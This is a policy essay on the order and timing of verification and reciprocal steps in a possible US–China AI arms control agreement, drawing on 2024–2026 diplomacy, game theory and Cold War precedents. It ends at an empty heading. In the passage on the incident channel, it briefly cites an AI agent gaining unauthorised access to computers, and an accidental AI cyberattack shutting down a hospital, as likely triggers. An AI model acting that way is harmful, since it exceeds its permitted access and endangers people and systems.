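# The order and timing of verification and reciprocal commitments in AI arms control

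## What would an AI arms control agreement involve, and what have the United States and China agreed so far?

In arms control, rival states agree to restrict their own weapons, or their use of them, because each expects to be safer if the other accepts the same restriction. Governments have signed such treaties on battleships, nuclear missiles and chemical weapons. By early December 2026, the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, had signed no such treaty on AI, and neither had accepted a binding restriction on it that the other could check. They had agreed to keep talking about AI risks and to set up a channel for warning each other of accidents. American officials said the two presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions.

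Anyone drafting an AI arms control agreement has to decide on sequencing, meaning the order and timing of the parties' steps. A government that opens its data centres to foreign inspectors before the other side has given anything up may reveal secrets without getting anything in return. But if each government waits for the other to go first, neither may act.

### The parts of an agreement

Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will allow a very large AI training run on its territory without telling the other in advance. A training run is the period, usually weeks or months, in which a developer's chips process data to produce a model. A convenient measure of its size is training compute, the total computation that goes into the model. The two governments might set the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations, the figure California uses in its law on frontier AI developers.

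The rule against undeclared runs is the limit, meaning a binding restriction on what a party may build, train, deploy or do. It is a mild limit, and a stricter one would cap the size of runs or ban some entirely.

The next step is a baseline declaration, in which each government would list its large data centres, the AI chips inside them and the runs already under way. Without that list, later evidence would be hard to interpret. An inspector who counts 40,000 chips at a site learns little without knowing whether it held 40,000 or 10,000 a year earlier.

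Verification means gathering evidence about compliance and then judging whether a party is keeping its commitments, a step people tend to overlook. For example, a satellite photograph may show a new building with a large power supply, but someone still has to decide whether an undeclared training run is happening inside, and how sure they need to be before accusing a nuclear power of cheating.

Finally, the parties need a way to respond to violations. The injured side might demand an explanation, start undeclared runs of its own, or bring back trade restrictions it had lifted as part of the deal. Some agreements settle this beforehand with a snapback, a rule that quickly restores penalties after a violation.

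Detection lag is the time between the start of a violation and the other side learning of it. If a secret training run takes 100 days, a government that finds out on day 20 can protest while the model is still unfinished. By day 150, the model exists and its owner has had time to copy and use it. The concern is breakout, a rapid move from compliance to a prohibited capability before anyone else can respond.

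### What outsiders can and cannot see

Advance declaration is a popular example because very large training runs are physically conspicuous. A modern AI chip can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a developer might get 40 per cent of that in training. At this rate, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips running for 100 days. With cooling and networking, each chip might draw 1.4 kilowatts, so the run needs around 40 megawatts, roughly the average consumption of 30,000 American homes. The figures change with every generation of chips, but a site like that needs a substation, heavy cooling equipment and tens of thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Satellites can photograph the site, and sales records can show where the chips went.

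A developer could get around this by splitting the run across ten sites of 4 megawatts each, which look much more like ordinary data centres, though splitting makes training slower and more awkward. It could also rent computing power in someone else's data centre, and an outside observer who found the building would not necessarily know who the customer was. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced chips on 16 November 2026, and that the new rules cover overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power.

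A more awkward problem is that capability can spread without a large training run. In April 2026, the White House science office accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, the Los Angeles Times reported. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In its memo, the office said this costs a fraction of what the original model did, but it did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing the practice. A distilled model could nearly match a model above the threshold while its own training stayed well below it, and both governments would still be in full compliance.

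Once training ends, inspectors have little left to observe. A finished model is a file that its owner can copy, move to another country or alter with a little more training, all without a new building. Military use is even harder to check. Lonergan, writing on the defence policy site War on the Rocks (2026), lists what armed forces want from AI: intelligence analysis, advice to commanders, target recommendations, autonomous movement and routine office work. The same model might do several of these jobs. An inspector can count the missile tubes on a submarine, but a rule that a person must approve each strike may exist only as a software setting, which a programmer could change the day after the inspector leaves.

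Inspecting an AI system's software would help verify compliance, but it would also show the inspector how the system works. Lonergan writes that the difficulty of detecting cheating and of getting states to disclose their capabilities impedes AI arms control. She adds that nobody knows what military advantages AI will bring, which makes great powers reluctant to accept constraints now. The general climate for arms control is also poor. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

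### Confidence-building measures and arms control

Because of these obstacles, Lonergan recommends judging the current US–China arrangements as confidence-building measures. These are voluntary steps, such as hotlines or notifications, that make rivals less likely to misread each other. Unlike arms control, they do not limit a state's capabilities or actions.

If the two governments only promise to try to tell each other about large training runs, that is a confidence-building measure. It becomes arms control if a treaty forbids undeclared runs, gives each side the right to check, and sets consequences for cheating, even though the notifications might be worded identically.

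The Cold War has many precedents for the voluntary kind. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the United States used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. A 1972 agreement on incidents at sea aimed to keep encounters between their navies from becoming crises. In 1987 the two governments agreed to establish Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanent offices for exchanging messages, and in 2013 the centers' work was extended to cyber incidents. Barack Obama used the line on 31 October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

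Lonergan acknowledges that such measures can be weak. They usually lack verification and enforcement, so a state can easily abandon them. Russia did so in 2023, when it stopped sharing the information about its armed forces that the Vienna Document, a European transparency agreement, calls for. Negotiating such measures can also become an end in itself. They are useful mainly in a crisis and as a source of early warning. If states have already formed a habit of notifying each other, a sudden departure from it alerts the others that something has changed.

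### From Geneva to Lima, 2024

The diplomatic record on AI begins in November 2023, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, and authorised talks on AI risk. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Los Angeles Times reported, citing four people who attended, that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls, the US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation, gave a similar account in an interview in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit*. He called the Chinese side professional and courteous but said it had sought geopolitical advantage.

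The named witnesses are all American, and a less cynical reading is possible. Export controls restrict access to computing power, which is what a compute threshold would measure. A government that already has trouble buying chips therefore has some reason to ask whether a proposal about computation is a safety measure or another way of holding it back. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, made a similar point when he told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American initiative to restrict a capability as a trap. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was also in Geneva, suspects instead that Beijing pleads that it is behind to get easier terms and larger concessions. Under either reading, the Geneva talks produced no concrete commitments.

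The only result that year came in November, when Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." The statement covers only that decision, so it is narrower than the accord the Los Angeles Times describes, which would keep AI out of nuclear command and control altogether. It does not rule out using AI for early warning, intelligence analysis or preparing options for a leader. Lonergan sees danger in these supporting roles because a false warning or a skewed list of options could push a human towards escalation. The statement also included no means of checking compliance. Nuclear command procedures are among both governments' most closely guarded secrets, so each can only take the other's word.

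### Beijing and Washington, May to September 2026

Sullivan said he had urged Donald Trump's incoming administration to continue the talks, but it at first showed little interest. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that this changed in spring 2026, when Mythos, a new model from the American company Anthropic with an unusual ability to break into computer systems, alarmed both governments. Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in July that he and Xi had agreed there to launch talks on AI.

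The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the May summit does not mention AI. It lists Chinese commitments to buy 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year of American farm goods, which outsiders can check by counting the purchases. On AI, the summit produced an intention to meet, which outsiders could check only by seeing whether the meeting took place.

China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the United States and China had held their first dialogue on AI during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). In New York, where US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, American officials proposed a mechanism for reporting AI incidents that affect national security.

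Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. Both governments announced, separately and in writing, that they would hold a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, though each gave it a different name, and that they would establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, gave November as the date of the next round, and the American text set the same deadline. This is the firmest part of the record because the two announcements contain the same commitments.

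However, it was not clear which incidents would trigger use of the channel or what each side would tell the other, as Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need technical staff for this work. Triolo's example of a likely trigger was an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

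Each side could check that the line works by sending a test message, but it would be harder to check whether the other is reporting everything. If a Chinese agent broke into an American hospital's network, American investigators might find it themselves and would then notice that no warning had come. They would have no such clue if a dangerous accident stayed inside a Chinese laboratory. China would face the same difficulty with American incidents. According to Lonergan, the September outcome contains no verification or enforcement and does not restrain either country's AI development.

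### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent described the plan for the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. Beyond the incident channel, the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging testing methods would be modestly useful, since two governments that measure danger differently will struggle to agree on any threshold. Six days after the speech, the Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to chips. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, so the dispute from Geneva was still unresolved when the two presidents met again.

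Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Pacific economies. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a rule for military AI. According to The Straits Times, the rule was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." Bessent counted the agreement among the trip's main achievements.

No written statement from the talks contains the understanding, as VOA noted. The Chinese government's account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain always under human control, but it doesn't mention military decisions. Trump, Xi and Putin also issued a joint declaration the same day. Its four short points, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), include a dialogue on nuclear risks but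 don't mention AI. So the public evidence for the understanding is one American official's description of a private conversation. The description may well be accurate, but China has not publicly committed itself to those words, so there would be little on the public record to contradict a later denial.

The wording is loose, too. In the same interview, Bessent spoke of involving humans in "any military decisions" and then of barring autonomy for "major military actions," which is a much narrower rule. A commander who approves an air campaign and then lets an AI system choose the targets has arguably satisfied a rule about launching operations. Even a precise text would be hard to verify, because outsiders can't tell whether a person using military software weighed the decision or merely pressed a button.

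Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when negotiations would start. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that Trump had rejected any "globalist regulation" of AI in a speech to the summit that same week. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since two governments could agree on guardrails without a global regulator, but they give little idea of what Trump would sign.

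Both governments had scheduled a round of dialogue for November, the only commitment in the record that came with a date. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described it as due, with no public word on who would staff the incident channel. The Chinese readout of 19 November does not mention a session, and neither do the press accounts of Trump's briefing and Bessent's interview. Officials may have met quietly around the summit, but neither government has confirmed the session or the opening of the channel.

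### What a binding agreement would have to settle

These exchanges required neither government to rely much on the other's good faith, which may be why they were possible. VOA reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. Center advised the negotiators to have a formula for verifying whatever China agreed to. Chinese negotiators would presumably also want a way to verify American promises.

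To agree on a binding rule on training runs, the United States and China would have to make three choices they have so far avoided in their talks. First, they would have to decide who moves first. The United States, which has more computing power to declare, could publish its list of data centres before China does, or insist that they exchange lists on the same day. Second, they would have to decide how large each step should be. A government could open a single site as a trial, or all its sites at once. Third, they would have to decide whether inspections begin before the rule takes effect, at the same time, or only after it has been in force for a while.

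## Why does the order of steps affect whether a promise can be trusted?

If a company breaks a contract, its partner can take it to court. Both know this when they sign, so they can do business without much trust. The economist Schelling (1980) observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* that being open to lawsuits helps a company because it makes its promises believable. Governments have little ability to bind themselves this way. No court could force the United States or China to honour an AI treaty, so before each step, each government has to ask whether the other will still want to keep its word after getting what it wanted.

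Suppose the United States and China could each make a concession, such as giving up its largest training runs, that would leave it 10 points worse off and the other 15 points better off, on an arbitrary scale. If both concede, each ends up 5 points better off than in an unrestrained race. But whatever the other side does, a government is 10 points better off if it holds back. Each knows the other has this incentive, so both hold back and gain nothing, although both would have preferred the exchange. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and scholars of international politics call the inability to make a believable promise a commitment problem. Talking doesn't solve it, because a government that plans to cheat will make the same promises as an honest one.

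The calculation changes if the two governments expect to deal with each other afterwards. A government caught cheating might lose trade concessions, later treaties or warnings about accidents. The total value of what it would lose is called the continuing value, F. A government that cheats on the exchange saves 10 but loses F, so its promise is believable only if F is at least 10. If F is 4, the exchange fails, even though both sides want it and have something to lose.

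### Dividing the exchange into small steps

Schelling proposed dividing a bargain into small steps. He imagined two parties who would each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did. Whoever pays first may get nothing in return, so neither pays. If they contribute in small instalments, each can stop as soon as the other does, and neither risks more than one instalment. Negotiators used similar reasoning in staged deals with North Korea and Iran.

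In the example, each government might make its concession in ten equal steps, with both acting on the same day each month. With each step, a government gives up 1 and the other side gains 1.5. The steps are reciprocal, meaning that each government acts only if the other does too. Suppose first that cheating is discovered before the next step is due. A government that cheats at step 5 saves 1 but loses 2.5, because the other side stops and the five remaining steps would have brought the cheat a net 0.5 each. Cheating starts to look attractive only near the end. At step 10 there are no further steps to lose, so a government that cheats saves 1 and loses only F. The whole series therefore holds if F is at least 1, whereas the single exchange needed an F of at least 10.

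Delays in detecting cheating make this worse. If cheating stays hidden for two more steps, a government can skip steps 8, 9 and 10 while the other side keeps making concessions. The government saves 3 before anyone notices, so F must be at least 3.

In general, a party's gain from cheating before detection must not exceed its loss from being detected. That loss is F plus the net gain it would have made from the remaining steps. If a party gives up C in total over n equal steps, and its cheating stays hidden for L further steps, the rule is hardest to satisfy at the end of the series, when only F is left to lose. The condition is then (1 + L) × C/n ≤ F.

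Smaller steps don't always help, because if the governments fit more steps into the same ten months, more of them fall within the detection lag. Except in the first two rows, the table assumes that a violation takes two months to come to light, just too late to stop the step due that day.

| Schedule | Cost of each step | Steps a cheat can skip before detection | F needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
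| One exchange | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 monthly steps, cheating seen before the next | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 monthly steps | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 20 steps over 10 months | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 100 steps over 10 months | 0.1 | 21 | 2.1 |
| 20 monthly steps | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |

Dividing the same ten months into 100 steps instead of 20 barely helps, because a party that cheats can still skip about two months of concessions, a burden of 2 units, before the other side detects it. To reduce that amount, the parties have to detect cheating faster or slow down the whole schedule. For AI, detection time would depend heavily on what the agreement limits.

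The parties also need something they can observe. Schelling noted that a bargain may have to specify something measurable even when this isn't what the parties want, as when an employer pays a salesman by sales because effort is hard to see. Similarly, two governments may agree to limit training compute because it is easier to measure than military usefulness, which is their actual concern. Distillation would still be a way around the limit, whatever the order and timing of the parties' steps.

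### The last step

Suppose now that F is zero because the two governments expect nothing from each other after the series ends. Neither has anything to lose by cheating at step 10, so both cheat. Both can predict this at step 9, so they know that cooperating then won't secure cooperation at step 10, and they cheat at step 9 too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step, back to step 1. A series of small steps is therefore no more believable than a single exchange if both governments know when it ends and expect nothing from each other afterward.

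Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, attaches little practical importance to the argument that cooperation unravels from its last step, since it depends on both sides knowing exactly when cooperation will end. If either side thinks another step may follow, it still has something to lose by cheating. This favours treaties with no expiry date, or with an expected renewal. New START had a known final date, although its parties had more serious problems by the time it arrived.

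Martin and Schlag (2019), in *Split it up to Create Incentives*, suggest another solution. They assume that people don't bother to cheat for a very small gain, perhaps because it would be embarrassing or not worth the thought. If the last step is small enough, the party who owes it will take it, and expecting that step gives the parties a reason to take the larger ones before it. They illustrate this with a passenger crossing the river Styx. A passenger who pays in advance may never arrive, but has no reason to pay after stepping ashore. So the passenger pays on reaching the dock, while still in the boat, and the ferryman then lets them off. This last step is small because it takes the ferryman almost no effort, though it matters a great deal to the passenger.

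An AI agreement could end in a similar way, perhaps with a certificate that a country's data centres comply. The certificate would be easy to issue and valuable to companies that want to buy chips. But this works only if the last step is minor, because I don't expect governments to ignore a large military advantage.

Martin and Schlag also found that equal steps take more rounds than necessary. A party that cheats early loses many future gains, so the early steps can be larger than the later ones. In one of their examples, where players ignore gains below 1 per cent of the total surplus, a buyer and a seller need 50 rounds of equal size but only 18 if the sizes are matched to the players' incentives.

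The worked example also needs fewer steps if they shrink over time. With F at 1 and prompt detection, the whole concession can be made in ten equal steps or in five steps of 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1, but not in four. A government that cheats at the first of the five steps saves 3 but loses F and a net 3.5 from the remaining steps. If it cheats at the fourth, it saves 1.5 and loses exactly 1.5.

### Steps that cannot be taken back

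In the example so far, a government that catches the other cheating stops making concessions but does not recover the ones it has already made. Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, studied the general case, in which two players can raise their level of cooperation but never lower it. They mention disarmament as an application, because complex weapons may be hard to rebuild once destroyed.

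If concessions are irreversible, neither side has to worry that the other will undo its concessions, but both lose the most obvious punishment, which is to undo their own. The only threat left is to withhold future increases in cooperation. The parties therefore can't go straight to full cooperation, because they would then have nothing left to withhold.

Lockwood and Thomas avoid a last step by letting the series run for ever, and they worked out the fastest schedule the parties could sustain. When costs and benefits are proportional to the size of the concession, as in the worked example, each step is a constant fraction of the one before. With a cost of 10, a benefit of 15 and very patient governments, that fraction is about two-thirds, so the steps cost roughly 3.3, 2.2, 1.5 and so on. After ten steps each side has made about 98 per cent of its concession, though neither ever finishes.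 Impatience can rule out cooperation. With these numbers, a government that values next period's gains at less than two-thirds of this period's will never take the first step.

Their result is less encouraging when each further concession brings less benefit. The last few concessions may then add little for either side but still require a sacrifice, and cooperation levels off below the best level. In one of their examples, players who value the next period at 80 per cent of the present one reach only 80 per cent of that level. The shortfall shrinks as players become more patient.

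Most AI limits would probably be easier to reverse than the destruction of a warhead. A company can restart a paused training run, and a government can close a data centre it had opened to inspectors. An injured side could therefore punish cheating by resuming the race, which makes cheating less attractive. But a cheater could also restart quickly, so reversible limits increase the risk of breakout. Destroying chips would reduce that risk, but it would also remove the easiest form of retaliation.

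### Acting together or taking turns

The two governments could also alternate, with the United States taking a step, China checking it, and China then taking the matching step. If the United States skips its tenth step, China sees this and skips its own. The United States then saves 1 and loses 1.5, so it has a reason to comply even if its F is zero. China's tenth step comes last, so China would save 1 by skipping it and lose only F. China's F therefore has to be at least 1 for China to have no incentive to cheat.

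Acting together requires both governments to have a continuing value of 1, while taking turns requires it only of the one that goes last. If one side has much more to lose from a breakdown in relations, it makes sense for that side to go last. The side that goes first still has to believe in the other's continuing value, and may lose one step if it is wrong. A government might accept this risk partly to signal its intentions.

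Whether parties move simultaneously or take turns matters less in a long series of steps. Lockwood and Thomas found that parties can sustain anything by moving simultaneously that they can sustain by taking turns, and that the advantage of moving simultaneously fades as the parties become more patient. Taking turns gives each side a natural moment to check the other, but if every check takes a month, twenty turns take nearly twice as long as ten simultaneous steps. Martin and Schlag's three-player examples involve a similar trade-off. Reaching one target took 19 rounds of alternating moves, or 57 moves in all, compared with 37 rounds when everyone moved at once.

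### When a government doubts the other's intentions

The calculations above assume that each side knows what the other would lose by cheating. In practice, an American official might think it quite possible that China will break any agreement at the first opportunity, and a Chinese official might think the same of the United States.

*Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models two partners, neither of whom knows whether the other is inclined to cooperate or betray. Together they decide how much is at stake as the relationship develops, starting low and raising the stakes over time. In a companion model, *Starting Small and Commitment*, cooperative partners can get started no matter how pessimistic they are about each other.

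Suppose, in the example, that one government thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the other will cheat immediately, and otherwise expects it to comply throughout. A single exchange offers a 60 per cent chance of gaining 5 and a 40 per cent chance of losing 10, for an average loss of 1. If the government can lose only 1 in the first step while learning which kind of partner it has, the average becomes a gain of 2.6. It should be willing to try even if it puts the chance of betrayal at 80 per cent. If it can lose only 0.1 in the first step, it could accept a chance of up to 98 per cent.

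A clever cheat could behave well while the stakes were low and wait to betray its partner until it had more to gain. In the best outcomes of the second model, the two kinds of partner can be told apart quickly, but only if the stakes rise slowly enough that a cheat doesn't benefit from waiting. A few successful small exchanges are weak evidence about a government that has reason to be patient. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up would be a reasonable first trial, but a year of honest accident reports wouldn't reveal much about how either country would behave under a cap on training.

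The first step should be small because intentions are in doubt, and the final one because of the last-step problem, so the largest steps would go in the middle. Steps of 0.5, 2, 3, 2, 1.5 and 1, for example, add up to the full concession, and the schedule still holds when F is 1. Schelling also saw small early bargains as a way to make later offers safer. Proposing a deal can make a government look desperate for one, but a history of routine agreements reduces that risk.

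### Where smaller steps do not help

Dividing a bargain into steps works best when each side can see exactly what the other has done. Guéron (2015), in *Failure of gradualism under imperfect monitoring*, found that when players make irreversible contributions to a shared project, gradual cooperation can fail if there is even slight noise in what they observe of each other's contributions. A contribution that falls slightly short looks much like a full one that was measured badly, so each player is tempted to give slightly less. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, show more generally that patience and the precision of monitoring together limit how strong the incentives to cooperate can be. Making steps smaller than inspectors can reliably measure would therefore be a mistake.

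Penalties also have to be divisible, so that small violations can be punished. Schelling pointed out that a person can advance bit by bit if the other side's only possible response is drastic. If the only penalty in an AI treaty were to abandon it, a government that trained models 5 per cent above the limit might go unpunished, because the other government would not want to lose the whole treaty over such a small violation.

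Some concessions can't be divided. A government can open one data centre and keep nine closed, or lower a cap on training compute in stages, but it has to reveal the location of a secret laboratory all at once. Suppose a government loses 6 by making the indivisible part of a concession and 4 by making the rest, which can be split into four steps. If the large part comes last, F must be at least 6. If it comes first, the later steps are worth a net 2 to a government that complies, so an F of 4 is enough. Putting the indivisible part early makes it easier to enforce, but suspicious governments then have to begin with their largest risk.

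When an act can't be divided into stages, the parties can sometimes attach conditions to the events that lead up to it. In Schelling's example of a threat, a man who wants to kick a dog is penalised for each step he takes towards it. Finishing an AI model is a single event, but its developer first has to obtain chips, connect them to power and begin training, and a treaty could set a separate response to each of these steps.

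A decisive lead is a harder problem because it can destroy F, the continuing value of cooperation that deters cheating. Suppose that a government three steps ahead could dictate terms and no longer need the other's cooperation. If cheating is detected promptly, the cheating government gets only one step ahead before the other side stops, and the prospect of losing F still deters it. If cheating stays hidden for two more steps, the government reaches the decisive lead before anyone responds, and F disappears however large it was at the start. Fearon describes something similar in civil wars, where a faction that gains power can permanently weaken its opponents with a single betrayal and so has no retaliation to fear.

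Whether AI could provide such a lead is uncertain. An essay published by Lawfare argues that the US–China race for AI supremacy is misguided, but accepts that the winner might gain unassailable military dominance. But a rival that can narrow the gap by distillation may not stay behind for long. Even if AI can't provide such a lead, the belief that it can could undermine trust. If Chinese leaders think one secret American training run could settle the contest, they will give little weight to what the United States would lose by being caught, and American leaders would reason the same way about China.

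### Why a long future makes the terms harder to settle

The analysis so far suggests that governments should want their relationship to last, since a longer future means more to lose by cheating. Fearon agrees about enforcement. In his model two states first bargain over which agreement to adopt and then decide, continuously, whether to keep it. An agreement is enforceable when

rD ≤ ln[(a + c)/(a − z)]

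for each state. Here r is the rate at which the state discounts the future, D is the detection lag, z is what it gets each year from cooperating, a is what it gets each year from undetected cheating, and c is its yearly loss if cooperation collapses.

Suppose cooperation is worth 5 a year to each side, undetected cheating is worth 15, and both sides get nothing once the agreement collapses. A government that discounts the future by 10 per cent a year will comply if cheating would be detected within about four years. If it discounts by 30 per cent, perhaps because its leaders expect to lose office soon, the limit falls to about 16 months. These limits are generous because the model assumes that a cheat gets no lasting advantage from the years it spent cheating, which is doubtful for AI.

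But the same long future makes each state bargain harder. Better terms bring benefits every year the agreement lasts, so they are worth holding out for, and a patient government minds the wait less. In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal improves on no deal by a fifth more than the worse deal does. The average delay in the slowest case is then a year at a discount rate of 10 per cent and, by the same formula, would be two years at 5 per cent. The model allows only two deals, and Fearon acknowledges that the theoretical prediction is unclear when states can keep offering compromises.

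Some evidence from the early Cold War supports this. In a memo of June 1955, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not keep matching American military output and that Washington shouldn't give up this bargaining power for little in return. Fearon reads this as a decision to bear the cost of an arms race in the hope of better terms later. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, whose work Fearon discusses, concluded instead that most American officials preferred the race to any agreement they could realistically get. The memo is consistent with both accounts. By the time of the 1972 arms limitation agreement, satellites had made verification feasible, and the main disputes were over which missiles to count and how many each side could keep.

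American and Chinese officials could easily hold out over AI. If Washington expects its chip restrictions to widen its lead, it has a reason to wait, and so does Beijing if it expects its chipmakers to catch up. Fearon also predicts that states will settle for vague commitments, or not bargain seriously at all, when they think a binding deal could not be enforced. The results of the 2026 summits fit that prediction, though they would look much the same if neither government wanted limits.

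Two governments negotiating a two-year rule on declaring large training runs would have less to gain by holding out for perfect terms than they would over a longer one. But they would know the expiry date from the start, so unless both expected to renew the rule, the temptation to cheat would grow as that date approached.

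## Should verification come before the limits, with them or after them?

A series of matching steps works only if each government can see what the other has done. Often it sees only what the other lets it see, so the two have to agree on when that access begins. The United States and the Soviet Union first argued about this timing in 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb.

### The Baruch and Gromyko plans

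On 14 June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an international authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity that could yield a bomb, and would license and inspect the rest. Baruch warned that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He wanted the system in "effective operation," with punishments that no great power could veto, before the United States stopped making bombs and disposed of its existing ones.

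International ownership would also have simplified inspection. If only the authority may run a dangerous plant, any such plant in other hands is a violation, and inspectors don't have to work out what its owner intends.

Five days later, the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would sign a convention banning atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months of its taking effect, and pass laws within six months to punish violators. The N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* reported that he also wanted two committees, one to study the exchange of scientific information and the other to advise on preventing harmful uses. The United States could therefore have been dismantling its bombs while a committee was still discussing how to check on other states. In *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*,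 the American ambassador called the proposal disingenuous and complained that it obscured the basic issue of inspection.

Goldschmidt, the French delegation's scientific adviser, later described each side's fears in *A forerunner of the NPT?*. The United States was shrinking its army and relied on the bomb to contain the Soviet divisions in Europe, so it wanted to see inside the Soviet Union before giving the bomb up. The Soviet Union relied on keeping the locations of its factories and bases secret as protection against atomic attack. Under the American plan, the authority would begin by surveying the world's uranium, which would bring foreign staff into the Soviet Union early. The Americans would hand over their technical knowledge first, then their plants and nuclear material, and their finished weapons last. The United States would therefore have kept the bomb, possibly for years, while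 knowing more about where Soviet targets were.

Gromyko complained in the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947) that making the ban wait for a full control system postponed it indefinitely. He made a narrower and better complaint in the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). The American plan had a detailed programme for inspecting sources of raw materials but gave no date for inspecting the plants that made nuclear fuel. In 1946, the only industrial-scale nuclear plants were American. The plan would therefore have opened Soviet territory early and American factories at an unspecified time. Even a government that agrees verification should come before the limits may object to the order of the inspections.

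The two positions moved closer. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a Soviet scientific adviser warned in October 1946 that his government seemed to oppose verification altogether, and in November Stalin approved adding international inspection to the Soviet proposals. In June 1947, Gromyko offered a commission with its own inspectors, who would have access to mines, plants and stockpiles from the moment a convention took effect. He also accepted an amendment to set up the inspection agency beforehand. But he wanted the ban settled first, since he saw no sense in controlling what states had not yet agreed to prohibit.

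A better schedule might not have saved the talks. Stalin launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and the first Soviet reactor started up days before the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. The dispute is good evidence of the risks each order poses to a country, but weaker evidence that the order prevented a deal, because a government that doesn't want a limit can always object to the timing.

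### Checking the weapons a state keeps

By 1961, the United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons, and both accepted that verification should accompany disarmament. That June, the American draft principles in the State Department's *Telegram 5919 to certain diplomatic missions* would have let the parties begin a new stage of disarmament only after they had carried out and verified the previous stage and agreed how to verify the new one.

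Nikita Khrushchev explained the Soviet view to John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, on 27 July 1961. In the Soviet record, *Continuation of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961), he said that each stage of disarmament should have its own monitoring, limited to what the parties had agreed for that stage. He said that inspecting everything before disarmament began would be "nothing other than intelligence," and that what the Americans saw might encourage them to abandon disarmament. He would let inspectors go anywhere once disarmament was complete, because there would be nothing left to spy on.

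In 1961, Khrushchev had a weak missile force to hide. That September, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had at most about 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States, far fewer than many officials in Washington had feared. Full inspection would have confirmed how few there were.

But inspecting only the current stage leaves a large gap. Suppose a treaty allows each side 100 missiles, and a government declares 150 and destroys 50 in front of inspectors. The inspectors can't confirm that only 100 remain unless they may also count the missiles the government kept and look for others it never declared.

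The American draft of a joint statement included a sentence requiring verification that the forces each side retained stayed within agreed levels. The Soviet negotiator, Valerian Zorin, accepted everything except that sentence. In *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*, McCloy and Dean advised Kennedy to drop it, because refusing to do so would look like a pretext for avoiding agreement and they could restate the demand in a separate letter. McCloy sent the letter on 20 September. Zorin replied the same day that his government accepted control over disarmament but opposed control over armaments. The joint statement, which the United Nations circulated, tied control to the measures under way in each stage and left the dispute unresolved.

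An AI agreement could have the same gap. If American inspectors watched China disconnect 20,000 chips, they would learn that those chips were off, but not how many others were running in another province.

### When no level of inspection works

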